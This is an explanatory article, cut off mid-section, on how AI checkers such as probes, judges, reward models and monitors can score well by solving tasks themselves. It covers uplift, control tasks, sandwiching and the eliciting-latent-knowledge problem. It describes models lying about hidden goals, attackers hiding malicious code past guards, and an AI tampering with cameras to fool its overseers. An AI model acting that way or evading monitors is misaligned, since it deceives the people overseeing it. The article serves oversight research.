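# When the checker solves the task itself in AI oversight

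## What it means for a checker to do the task itself

AI oversight means checking whether an AI system's answers are right and its actions acceptable. People do some of this by reading, but language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and coding agents, now write more text and code than anyone can review, and some of it is beyond the reviewers' expertise. Developers therefore give much of the work to other programs. A checker is any model, classifier or person that produces a verdict about another system or its output. The system it inspects is the target. The signal is what the target supplies to the checker, which can be an answer, an argument, written reasoning, or the target's activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text.

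A checker's high score is often evidence that the signal was informative. But a checker that could have done the task unaided may score just as well after learning little or nothing from the target, so the score alone is not enough to tell the two cases apart.

### Five kinds of checker

A probe is a small classifier that receives activations from the target and returns a label or a probability. Researchers train it on labelled examples and leave the target unchanged. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), researchers first used probes to find out what information a network's internal states contain, and have recently turned them into safety monitors.

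A reward model receives a prompt and a response and returns one number, meant to track the response's quality. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes how reward models are usually trained. People or automated metrics pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training pushes the chosen response's score above the rejected one's. Developers then use the score as the reward when they train another model.

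A language-model judge is a general-purpose language model with grading instructions. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that receive a question, a candidate answer and a reference answer, and return "correct" or "incorrect". A reference-free judge receives no reference answer, so it has to decide for itself what counts as correct.

A debate judge reads a question and other models' arguments, then gives a verdict on the disputed answer. In the protocol from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposes a solution and argues for it, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model reads the exchange and judges the solution.

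A monitor watches another model for particular behaviours, such as sabotage or deception, and returns a flag or a suspicion score. It may read the target's actions, its chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before its answer or action), or its activations. A monitor that reads activations is a probe. In *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), language models read an agent's transcript up to a given step, without the agent's reasoning, and rated how suspicious that step was from 0 to 100.

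When a checker returns a score instead of a yes or no, researchers often report its AUC (area under the curve). Draw one correct and one incorrect item at random. The AUC is the probability that the checker scores the correct one higher, with a tie counting as half:

AUC = Pr(S₁ > S₀) + ½ Pr(S₁ = S₀)

Here S₁ is the score of the correct item and S₀ is the score of the incorrect one. Suppose three correct answers score 9, 7 and 4, and two incorrect answers score 6 and 4. Of the six pairs, the checker orders four correctly, ties one and reverses one. Counting the tie as half, the AUC is 4.5/6, or 0.75. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering gives 1. For a monitor, harmful actions take the place of the correct items. AUC needs no cut-off between passing and failing, so it is convenient for comparing checkers that use different scales.

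AUC does not show how a judge arrived at its ranking. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Competence, Not Accuracy* that a judge can reach an AUC above 0.5 without reading the answers. If the target gets easy questions right and hard ones wrong, a judge that scores only how easy each question looks will tend to rank the right answers higher.

### The confound, its forms and its sources

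The confound arises when a checker succeeds because of its own ability rather than because of what the signal reveals about the target. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2026) examines a case where this mistake is easy to make. A language model receives the activations that a target computed while processing a text about, say, the United States, and has to name the country's currency. It may have read its answer, "dollar", off the activations, but it already knew what Americans pay with and needed at most the name of the country. On six categories of such facts, a method that reads activations averaged 64% with Llama 3.1 8B. The same model also averaged 64% without the activations, using only the input text and the question.

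That second figure is a checker-alone baseline, the checker's score on the same items without the signal. Subtracting it from the score with the signal gives the uplift, which here is zero. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues define uplift the same way for monitors in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), as the accuracy of an ideal monitor that sees the prompt and the chain of thought minus the accuracy of one that sees only the prompt. An ideal monitor's uplift cannot be negative, because extra text never lowers its accuracy, but a misleading signal can push a real checker's uplift below zero.

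The confound takes two forms. One is substitution, where the checker would give the same verdict without the signal. The currency question is probably an example, but equal average accuracy doesn't quite prove it, because a checker could be right about different items with and without the signal. Comparing the verdicts item by item would show whether they are the same.

In re-solving, the checker works out its own answer and uses the signal only for comparison. A judge that has arrived at 42 on its own will pass a target that answers 42 and fail one that answers 41. The verdict depends on the signal, but the standard is the judge's own answer. Chen and colleagues model reference-free judges this way, but only for questions with a single right answer and no grading rubric or outside evidence. The restriction is sensible because some checks don't require solving the task. For example, a checker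 can reject a physics answer for having the wrong units even if it could never have derived the answer itself.

Uplift detects substitution but can completely miss re-solving. Suppose a judge that can solve 80% of a set of free-text questions grades equal numbers of right and wrong answers by comparing them with its own solutions. It passes the 80% of right answers where its own solution is also right, and it fails essentially all the wrong ones, provided its mistakes never coincide with the target's. Its grading accuracy is therefore 90%. With the answers hidden, it can only guess, so its accuracy is 50%. The apparent uplift of 40 points comes entirely from the judge's own solutions.

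The effect of withholding the signal from a judge depends on what the signal is. If it is an argument about a fixed question, the judge can still answer the question without it. But if it is the answer being checked, the judge has nothing left to grade, and the useful comparison is with how often the judge solves the question itself. Debate researchers call this measurement direct QA. Elasky and colleagues report it for each of their judges, and it ranges from 12.5% for Gemini 3 Flash on abstract visual puzzles to 65.2% for Qwen3.5-35B on programming problems. They treat it as a gauge of task difficulty, since solving a problem is a different task from classifying someone else's solution.

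The ability behind either form has to come from somewhere, and there are two usual sources.

A checker can learn the task from labels during training. Hewitt and Liang (2019) raised this worry in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, about probes that predict the part of speech of each word in a sentence. If such a probe scores well, the activations may encode grammar, or the probe may have "just learned the task". It might identify the word from its activations and then look up a tag it memorised in training. If the activations preserve all the information in the input, a flexible enough probe with enough labelled examples can learn any task from them, including tasks that the target never performs.

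A checker can also get the ability to do the task from earlier training. A language model has learned about currencies, chemistry and a good deal of programming before anyone gives it an example of the checking task.

A control that works for one source of ability can be useless for the other. A probe without activations has no input, so it can do no better than output the most common label. The uplift from adding the activations will therefore look large whether the probe found grammar in them or merely memorised words. For ability learned from labels, the control has to apply to the training. Researchers can shrink the probe, give it fewer examples, or test how well it learns randomly assigned labels (a control task). With a language model that nobody trained on the checking task, there are no labels to randomise, so researchers have to withhold the signal or ask about something that general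 knowledge cannot supply.

Hollinsworth and colleagues built a test of that last sort. They took two models that both deny having the same hidden goal, one truthfully and the other lying. With the chain of thought removed, the transcripts have the same structure, so even a capable reader can't tell from the text which model is lying. A probe on the activations distinguished the lies from the honest denials with an AUC of 0.995. The team calls such lies introspective, because labelling them takes knowledge of the particular model. It contrasts them with contextual falsehoods, where the assistant contradicts something established earlier in the transcript and a competent reader could label the falsehood from the text alone.

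Many checkers draw on both sources, so ruling out one does not rule out the other. A reward model, for example, is usually a pretrained language model that developers train further on preference labels. Malik and colleagues found that the choice of pretrained model changes what the reward model is good at.

### One hundred questions

Suppose a judge answers 100 questions alone and gets 80 right. It then answers the same questions with the target's argument in front of it and gets 84 right. Matching the two runs question by question gives this:

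| | Right with the argument | Wrong with the argument | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 74 | 6 | 80 |
| Wrong alone | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

The 84% measures how reliable the whole arrangement is on questions like these, which may be all that someone who only wants correct answers needs. It is almost useless for measuring what the argument contributed, because a judge that scored 50% alone and 84% with the argument would produce the same figure.

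The 4-point uplift is the argument's net contribution. A judge that is already right 80 times out of 100 can gain at most 20 points, however good the argument. A small uplift for a strong judge is weak evidence that the argument was uninformative, because the judge may already have known most of its contents.

With the argument, the judge corrected 10 of its 20 errors and abandoned 6 of its 80 right answers (7.5%), for an uplift of 4. The same uplift could equally have come from 4 corrections and no losses, or from 20 corrections and 16 losses. The first judge would hardly respond to arguments, while the second would give way to good and bad ones alike, which is alarming if the target ever argues for something false.

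The 74 questions that the judge got right both times are harder to interpret. These results are consistent with substitution, but also with the judge following the argument closely and agreeing with it.

The 10 corrections and 6 losses could also be due to chance. McNemar's test, which Li and colleagues use for their own comparisons, uses only the questions where the outcome changed. If the argument made no difference on balance, each of the 16 changes would be equally likely to be a correction or a loss. A split of 10 to 6 or more uneven would then occur about 45% of the time, so this experiment gives no good reason to believe in any uplift. With 1,000 questions and the same proportions, there would be 100 corrections and 60 losses, and the probability would fall to about 0.2%. Language models also often vary between identical runs, so the argument may not have caused some of the changes.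 Running the judge alone twice would show how many changes to expect without it.

### Bias, contamination and shortcuts

Three other problems also make a checker's score misleading, and they call for different remedies.

Evaluator bias is a consistent preference for something irrelevant to the verdict. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes two well-known cases: position bias, where a judge favours a response because of its place in the order, and self-preference, where it favours its own outputs. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, measured several biases with pairs of responses that deserved a tie. Four of five judges preferred text with markdown formatting to plain prose with the same content, by 0.40 to 0.76 on a scale where 0 means no preference and 1 means always choosing the formatted version. Position bias was at most 0.04. Biases like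 these make verdicts less accurate, whereas a checker that does the task itself may be right nearly every time, so removing all bias from a judge would not remove the confound.

Test-set contamination means that a model saw the test items or their solutions in training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) documents this in a set of 500 software-repair tasks from public code repositories. Every frontier model tested could reproduce the original human fix or the wording of the problem for at least some tasks. Contamination inflates the checker-alone baseline, so it can contribute to the confound, but the confound can also occur without it. Chen and colleagues found that their judge, Claude Sonnet, could itself solve 62.6% of a widely used public set of graduate-level science questions and 54.7% of a newer set with matching subjects and difficulty.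 Prior exposure might explain some or all of the 7.9-point gap, but the judge's score on the newer set is still high enough for it to grade by re-solving.

Shortcut features are patterns in a dataset that happen to predict the label. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied probes that detect malicious requests with more than 98% accuracy on data like their training data. A simple classifier that only counts words and short phrases reached 84% to 100%. When the researchers made requests harmless but kept their form, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread", the probes still flagged most of them. One probe that scored 99.4% on familiar data caught none of the malicious requests in another collection. These probes had learned an easier task that coincides with the real one in some datasets. A checker that can do the real task should hold up on new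 data, so testing on new data exposes shortcuts but does little to detect a checker that solves the task itself.

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) found that deleting the problem statement but keeping the worked solution barely changed leading reward models' scores. Changing the numbers or disrupting the flow of the reasoning changed the scores a great deal. A checker whose scores barely depend on the problem is unlikely to be solving it. This control withholds the question and keeps the signal, here the worked solution, which is the reverse of a checker-alone baseline.

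## When it matters who did the work

Whether a checker's own ability spoils a result depends on what the result is for. A developer may want correct verdicts on tasks like those in the test. A researcher may want to learn what the target knows or computes. Others want to supervise work that the checker could not do itself, which is the aim of much research on overseeing very capable AI systems.

The confound can be harmless if the aim is correct verdicts on familiar tasks. Suppose a school has a language model mark algebra homework, and the model marks 98% of a trial batch correctly by working out every problem itself. If next term's homework resembles the trial batch, the school can rely on the model's marking. The pupils' mistakes must also be similar, because a marker that re-solves each problem will pass a wrong answer whenever it makes the same error as the pupil.

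If the aim is to learn about the target, a checker that solves the task itself is no help. When a language model answers "dollar" from its own knowledge, the answer gives the researcher no information about the target's activations. The answer can also be wrong about the target even when it is true. If the target had somehow learned that Americans pay in pesos, the correct report on the target would be "peso". A checker that relied on general knowledge would answer "dollar" and still score well on a test that uses true answers as labels.

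If the aim is to supervise harder work, a checker's test results can be misleading when it solves the tasks itself. Researchers need to know the right answers to score a checker, so they mostly test on tasks that somebody can already do, and a strong checker can often do them too. Its verdicts may get much worse on tasks it can't solve, and by then nobody will have the answers needed to detect the decline.

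### From tested tasks to harder ones

The worry about harder work comes down to a short argument:

1. The checker's measured accuracy is high.
2. The checker could have reached that accuracy without the target's help.
3. Future tasks will exceed the checker's ability.
4. So the measured accuracy gives no reason to expect accurate verdicts on those tasks.

A judge that could have solved every test question itself may still have read the arguments carefully, and careful reading might help it on harder questions, but the test can't provide evidence of either.

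The judge with 100 questions shows how much depends on the checker's competence, the probability that it would itself reach the correct answer. After reading the target's arguments, that judge kept 92.5% of its right answers and corrected half of its wrong ones. If those rates held on other questions, its accuracy at competence c would be

accuracy = 0.925c + 0.5(1 − c)

At a competence of 0.8 this gives the observed 84%, at 0.2 it gives 58.5%, and at zero it gives 50%. The two lower figures are probably optimistic, because questions that a good judge narrowly misses may be easier to put right than questions a judge can't begin to answer. The 0.5 is also estimated from only 20 questions, and a judge that got 98 right alone would leave only two.

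Researchers can measure accuracy and the checker-alone baseline, so the first two premises are simple to test in any given case. Most objections concern the step to harder tasks.

One objection is that checking is often easier than solving, so a checker can sometimes check a task that it couldn't do itself. There is some evidence for this. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models verify the steps of their own solutions to very hard mathematics problems, and compared the results with human annotations. Each model verified a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. This is a low bar, since a model that approved every step would score the same on both. To clear it, the models must have caught some of their own errors, but the comparison doesn't show how many.

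Other results are less encouraging. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that on problems of medium difficulty, models that were better at solving the problems were also more accurate at verifying solutions. On hard problems, better solving ability helped little, apparently because the models still couldn't handle the problems at all. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites an evaluation in which the model Qwen-2 was no better at checking answers to a set of factual questions than at answering them. That makes sense, because someone who doesn't know a fact usually has nothing to check it against.

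Checking can even be harder than solving. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that when a question has many correct answers, a solver needs to find only one, while a checker has to judge whatever answer it receives. For example, a solver asked for two networks that differ in structure can draw two with different numbers of links. Telling whether two arbitrary networks differ can be much harder.

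So the objection holds for tasks where an answer can be checked without solving the task, such as by substituting a number back into an equation. To find out whether a task is like this, researchers need to measure the checker's accuracy separately on questions it cannot solve, because an overall score also includes the questions it can solve.

Another objection is that a second solver is useful in its own right. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, argue that a method for extracting a model's knowledge can be worth having even if it is no more accurate than other sources, provided its errors are different. If a target and a checker each answer two-option questions correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, they agree on 68% of the questions. Their shared answer is right 94% of the time (0.64/0.68), compared with 80%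 for either alone.

But the gain depends on the checker's competence. If the checker can only guess on harder questions while the target is still right 80% of the time, the answers they agree on are right 80% of the time, the same as without the checker. Shared errors would shrink the gain too. A second solver's agreement is therefore reassuring on familiar tasks, but not on tasks where the checker is guessing.

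The third premise also treats the checker as fixed, but developers keep building better ones. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, modelled oversight as a game between a guard and an opponent trying to get past it. They gave language models Elo ratings, as in chess, for their skill in each role. In their model, skill in a role stays flat until general ability passes a minimum, then rises, then levels off once the player has mastered the task. Increasing a checker's general ability therefore doesn't improve its checking if it remains below the minimum.

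Above that point, oversight depends on whether the checker or the system being checked gains more from general ability. In debates, stronger models made better judges but not more persuasive debaters. In a game about hiding malicious behaviour in code, attackers gained more from general ability than guards did. Engels and colleagues also estimated the success of nested oversight, where a trusted model vets a slightly stronger one, which then vets a stronger one still. For a final system 400 Elo points above the original guard in general ability, the estimated chance of success was 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for three other games. These estimates come from simple games and fitted lines, so I would not rely on the exact numbers, but they give reason to doubt that better checkers will keep up automatically.

 

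Better checkers also make old tests less informative, because they leave the signal fewer errors to correct.

### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) presents a thought experiment about supervising work beyond one's own ability. A building called the SmartVault protects a diamond with many sensors and machines. The owner can watch the room through a camera but can't operate the machinery, so an AI does it. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate predicted footage, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and the AI searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good.

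Many of these action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond after a thief has taken it. The footage looks perfect, so the owner approves. But the predictor's calculations must reflect the tampering somewhere, or it could not have predicted the footage so accurately. This hidden information is the "latent knowledge" in the paper's title. Extra cameras would make tampering harder, but a capable enough planner might fool those too, and Christiano and colleagues want a method that works even in the worst case.

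The starting proposal is for developers to add a reporter to the predictor. The reporter is an extra output that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" The predictor is the target, and the reporter is the checker. Developers train the reporter on easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault and people can tell what happened, and hope it will also answer honestly in hard cases. Two very different reporters would do well in this training.

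The direct translator converts the predictor's inferences into human terms. Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human both make inferences with Bayes nets, networks of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. The human has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The translator searches the points for the diamond and outputs the matching value, whatever the camera shows.

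The human simulator takes only the actions and the video, including the predicted part, and works out what a person would conclude from them. If the footage would convince a person that the diamond is safe, the simulator answers that it is safe.

| What happens | Human's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A thief takes it in full view | Gone | Gone | Gone |
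| A thief takes it and fakes the footage perfectly | Safe | Gone | Safe |

Training data that people can label correctly contains only cases like the top two rows. Both reporters answer these perfectly, so they have the same loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The data therefore doesn't favour either reporter, and adding more of the same kind doesn't change that. Adding cases like the bottom row would make things worse, because the human's label there is wrong and training would penalise the translator for its honest answer.

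The human simulator is a checker that does the task itself. Its answers would stay the same if it lost access to the predictor's internal state and had only the video and the actions. But a checker-alone baseline would not distinguish it from the translator on easy cases, because anyone with the video can answer those, so the internal state doesn't improve either reporter's answers. The two reporters give different answers only where people have no reliable labels.

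Christiano and colleagues tried to solve this problem with better data. A person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then supply the labels. A reporter that imitates an ordinary observer would then get some answers wrong. But a reporter that reasons as well as possible with human concepts would avoid those mistakes and still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands. AI assistants could teach people more, but turning the predictor's knowledge into human science might take far more computation than training the predictor did.

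Another option was to favour simpler reporters, since the simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning and the translator needs only a kind of dictionary. But the dictionary may grow with the predictor while the model of the human stays the same size, so for a large enough predictor the simulator could be simpler. Penalising computation time looked more promising, because the translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done. Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists.

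Friedl, Ward and colleagues later proved theorems about the tie in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). Their example is a model trained on an engineer's labels to classify code as correct or incorrect. Even if every label is right, the model may learn to predict the engineer's judgment instead of whether the code is correct, and the two will differ only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to catch. They prove that if an evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, any system that performs optimally under every change in circumstances will simulate the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that doesn't favor any one of several equally capable systems may still produce a simulator.

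The result for perfect feedback is only about what may happen, and the proof gives no probability. The result also doesn't rule out methods that look inside the model or favour honest systems for some other reason. The theorems assume that the human and the AI share the same variables, so they don't cover cases where the AI has no concept corresponding to "diamond", which might be even harder.

Experiments by Mallen and colleagues give some idea of how often a probe learns to predict the model's output instead of the truth. They fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" did. With "Bob" in the prompt of one addition task, for example, the models accepted sums whose first digit was one too high. The researchers then trained probes on easy "Alice" questions and tested them on hard "Bob" questions. The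 best method mostly tracked the truth. Its AUC was just under 0.8, which recovered 75% of the gap between probes that followed Bob's errors (0.53 on average) and probes given the correct labels (0.87).

This is good evidence that the wrong generalisation is not inevitable. However, the models had an artificial habit of error, and the researchers knew all the answers. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) made the test harder by adding features that stand out more to a model than truth does. In some mathematics problems, for example, the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random. Neither probes trained on easy labelled tasks nor methods that use no labels performed reliably. What a human would believe could easily be such a feature, so success on ordinary datasets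 is weak evidence that a reporter will translate.

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) try to make use of the simulator by describing the evaluator, flaws included, in each training prompt, then describing an ideal evaluator after training. In one experiment a model judged users' one-digit sums, and its reward for agreeing with wrong ones depended on how suggestible the evaluator was. When the prompt described an evaluator who was not suggestible at all, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong sums, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without descriptions. Three of the nine training runs failed to learn the behaviour. The idea is appealing, but a model already knows how an ideal judge of one-digit sums would answer, while in the vault case it would have to extrapolate to an evaluator who knows things that no human knows.

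### Sandwiching

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to study this kind of supervision with existing models, called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task where a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than a group of experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts then grade the result. For instance, people with no medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a language model, and doctors would then assess it. The non-experts are in the position everyone would be in with an AI more capable than the experts, except that the experts can tell them afterwards whether they succeeded.

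In this design, the researchers choose overseers who can't do the task alone. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version with existing answer keys instead of experts. Participants answered multiple-choice questions with and without a chat assistant. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects. Others came from QuALITY, which asks about stories of around 5,000 words, and participants had only five minutes per question.

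| Accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The uplift was 18 points on MMLU and 28 on QuALITY. Bowman and colleagues excluded one of the five participants on each task because those two beat the model on their own, scoring 84% and 89%. They suspected that one had an unusual talent for trivia and the other for speed-reading. The exclusion is reasonable, because someone who can already do the task can't show whether the model helps people who can't. But the researchers acknowledge that it also makes cases where the assistant fails to help harder to observe.

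The gain over people alone is more impressive than the gain over the model alone. Participants distrusted the model's arithmetic and long chains of reasoning, and they could correct the errors they spotted. They would not have this advantage with a system that was better than them at everything. Even with this model, they sometimes accepted false claims made in a confident tone. They also saw the correct answer after each question, which helped them learn which strategies worked. Nobody could give them that feedback on a problem with no known answer.

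It also matters why the overseer is weak. The QuALITY participants had only five minutes per story, which wasn't enough time to read it, and a model could make up for that by finding the right passage. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used weaker language models in place of the non-experts and separated gaps in information from gaps in ability. Debate improved on direct QA when the judge lacked an article that the debaters could read. When everyone had the same information and the judge was just less capable, the benefit was small or absent. A sandwiching experiment that hides a document may therefore be weak evidence about overseers who have every document but can't follow the reasoning.

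Finally, sandwiching needs experts who can recognise a right answer, so it can't rule out that a system has learned to say what experts would believe. Such a system would pass, even though it would be a human simulator that simulates a better-informed human. Keeping the experts out of the experiment removes only one way for a model to learn this. Bowman and colleagues note that multiple-choice questions like theirs are fairly common on the web, so their model had already received some supervised training on the task before the non-experts began.

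## Control tasks for probes

Sandwiching depends on choosing an overseer who can't do the task. A probe can't do the task at first either, but training may teach it to. Hewitt and Liang raised this worry about part-of-speech probes, which might only be recognising words and looking up their tags.

A probe can score fairly well just by identifying the words. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) used a tagging task with 1,327 possible tags, which describe how each word combines with its neighbours. Giving every word its most frequent tag from the training data, regardless of context, was right 71.6% of the time.

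Researchers had often tried to limit the danger by keeping probes simple, but disagreed about how simple they should be. A linear probe computes one weighted sum of the activations for each label and picks the label with the largest sum, so it finds only information that is easy to extract. A probe with hidden layers can find information in more complicated forms, but it can also memorise more. Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure how much a given probe can memorise.

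### Random tags for words

They tested probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model that computes a vector of numbers for each word, taking the surrounding words into account. The sentences came from the Penn Treebank, a collection of text in which every word has one of 45 part-of-speech tags. They built the control task like this:

1. List every distinct word in the collection.
2. Draw one of the 45 tags at random for each word. Common tags come up more often, so that the random labels are about as varied as the real ones.
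3. Give every occurrence of a word the tag it drew, whatever the sentence. If "dog" draws the tag for prepositions, it counts as a preposition everywhere.
4. Train a new probe of the same design on the same activations with these labels, and test it on new sentences.

ELMo's knowledge of grammar is no help here, because the tags have nothing to do with grammar. The probe has to work out from the vector which word it is looking at, then recall the tag it memorised for that word. It can only do this for words that occurred in its training data, which sets a ceiling on its accuracy:

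ceiling = s + (1 − s) × c

Here s is the share of words in the test sentences that also occurred in training, and c is the chance of correctly guessing a new word's tag. If 97% of the words are familiar and a guess is right 10% of the time, the ceiling is 97.3%.

Each word must keep the same tag wherever it appears. If every occurrence were given a new random tag, nothing the probe memorised would help with new sentences, and even a huge probe would score no better than chance. The control would then give no information about the probe's capacity to memorise.

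Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, writes it as a difference between two runs with the same model, the same probe design and the same inputs, so only the labels change. Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech results include these, in per cent:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
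| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the large hidden-layer probe differ by only 0.1 points on real tags but by more than 21 points on random tags. The large probe could learn an arbitrary tag for nearly every word, so its 97.3% accuracy on real tags is weak evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech. The linear probe's 97.2% is better evidence, although it still memorised a lot for such a simple classifier, scoring 71.2% on random tags.

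Low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorised the real tags, not that it did. Hewitt and Liang trained ten probes of each kind and compared their mistakes. The hidden-layer probes were better at telling nouns from adjectives, but they often marked singular names ending in "s" as plural, such as "Systems" in the name of a company. Hewitt and Liang suspected that these probes had picked up signs of plurality and signs of being a name separately, then combined them. If so, the probes were putting together an answer that ELMo had not supplied.

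The second task was to find, for each word, the word it depends on grammatically. In the control, each distinct word was randomly assigned one of three targets: itself, the first word of the sentence, or the last. A bilinear probe, which scores pairs of words with a simple product of their vectors, reached 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control, for a selectivity of 6.6. A probe with one hidden layer reached 92.3% and 93.0%, for a selectivity of −0.7.

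Rejecting a flexible probe for low selectivity might mean missing information that the model really contains. After Hewitt and Liang adjusted each probe design for selectivity, a probe with two hidden layers still scored 92.8%, against 91.0% for a bilinear probe. They concluded that a bilinear probe cannot extract some of ELMo's information about sentence structure. But the two-layer probe's selectivity was only 3.0, so its extra accuracy could also have come from the probe itself.

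### Which limits on capacity worked

Hewitt and Liang tried six ways of restraining a probe. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 worked well for part-of-speech tagging, raising selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 while lowering accuracy by 0.1 points. Ten units are presumably too few to memorize thousands of arbitrary word-and-tag pairs, but enough to learn the regularities behind 45 real tags.

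Training on fewer sentences (4,000 or 400 instead of the full 39,832) also helped with parts of speech. A general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a long list of exceptions, so a small training set hinders memorising more than learning the rule. On grammatical dependencies, however, a small set also greatly reduced accuracy on the real task. Weight decay, which penalises large weights in the probe, was especially useful for dependencies, but only at the right strength.

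Dropout, the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, zeroes out random parts of a probe's input and hidden layers during training. It made the part-of-speech probes with hidden layers slightly less selective, although it helped the linear and bilinear probes. Stopping training early made little difference for parts of speech, but it improved the hidden-layer probes for dependencies.

Dropout and early stopping are standard remedies for overfitting, where a model does well on its training data and badly on new data. Memorising a tag for each word doesn't cause that problem, because the same words also appear in the test sentences. A probe can therefore score equally well on training and test sentences even if it is looking up words.

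### Layers and untrained networks

Selectivity can reverse the order of two layers. Earlier studies had found that probes on ELMo's first layer tagged parts of speech more accurately than probes on its second, which suggested that the first layer represented them better. Hewitt and Liang found the same small advantage in accuracy, but the second layer was more selective. They also tested an untrained network that received ELMo's basic word vectors and mixed them using random weights. With a linear probe, the results in per cent were:

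| Activations | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

From the first layer to the second, accuracy fell by 0.6 points on the real task and by 6.0 on the control task. Hewitt and Liang attribute this to the first layer being closer to the input, which makes it easier for a probe to identify words and use them to predict tags. On the second layer, the probe has to rely more on information other than the word's identity.

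This undermines the claim that the first layer represents parts of speech better, but it doesn't establish the opposite. The whole gain in selectivity comes from worse performance on random tags, and a layer that kept the same grammatical information but made individual words harder to identify would show such a gain too.

The untrained-network baseline keeps the real labels and replaces the activations, whereas a control task does the reverse. Zhang and Bowman had used an untrained network as a baseline a year earlier, in a study of LSTMs, a kind of network that reads text word by word. They trained LSTMs on translation, language modelling and other tasks, then trained classifiers to tag words from the networks' activations. For comparison, they trained classifiers for the same tagging on the activations of an LSTM with random, untrained weights.

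With all the labelled data, the untrained LSTM's accuracy was within 3 points of the best trained LSTM's on part-of-speech tagging, and within 8 on the task with 1,327 tags. With 1% of the data, its accuracy fell below that of every trained network and below that of giving each word its most frequent tag. The same reduction in data lowered the best trained network's accuracy on part-of-speech tagging by only 2 points.

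Zhang and Bowman suspected that classifiers trained on many examples were memorising combinations of neighbouring words and their tags. To test this, they trained classifiers to identify a neighbouring word from a single activation vector. The classifiers did better with activations from the untrained LSTM than with those from any trained one. An untrained network scrambles its input the same way every time, so a classifier with enough examples can partly learn to unscramble it.

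These results suggest that a large labelled dataset is a liability when the aim is to learn about the target. They also explain how accuracy can mislead researchers who compare a trained network with an untrained one. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, hidden-layer probes scored 97.1% on parts of speech with an untrained network and 97.0% with ELMo's second layer. Selectivity was 1.6 on the untrained network and 8.8 on the second layer, so the probes probably reached similar scores in different ways. Accuracy alone would have suggested that the second layer had learned nothing about parts of speech.

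### Does the control measure the probe?

Hewitt and Liang wrote that only the probe can learn a control task, since the model has no knowledge of the random labels. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found a result that is hard to reconcile with this claim. They studied GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with two ordinary probes and a new method that uses a trained prefix instead of an attached classifier. The prefix is a series of vectors, placed in front of the text, that steer the model into naming the tag itself. GPT-2's weights stayed fixed.

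They ran each method on real and random tags, both with GPT-2 as trained and with its weights reset at random. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

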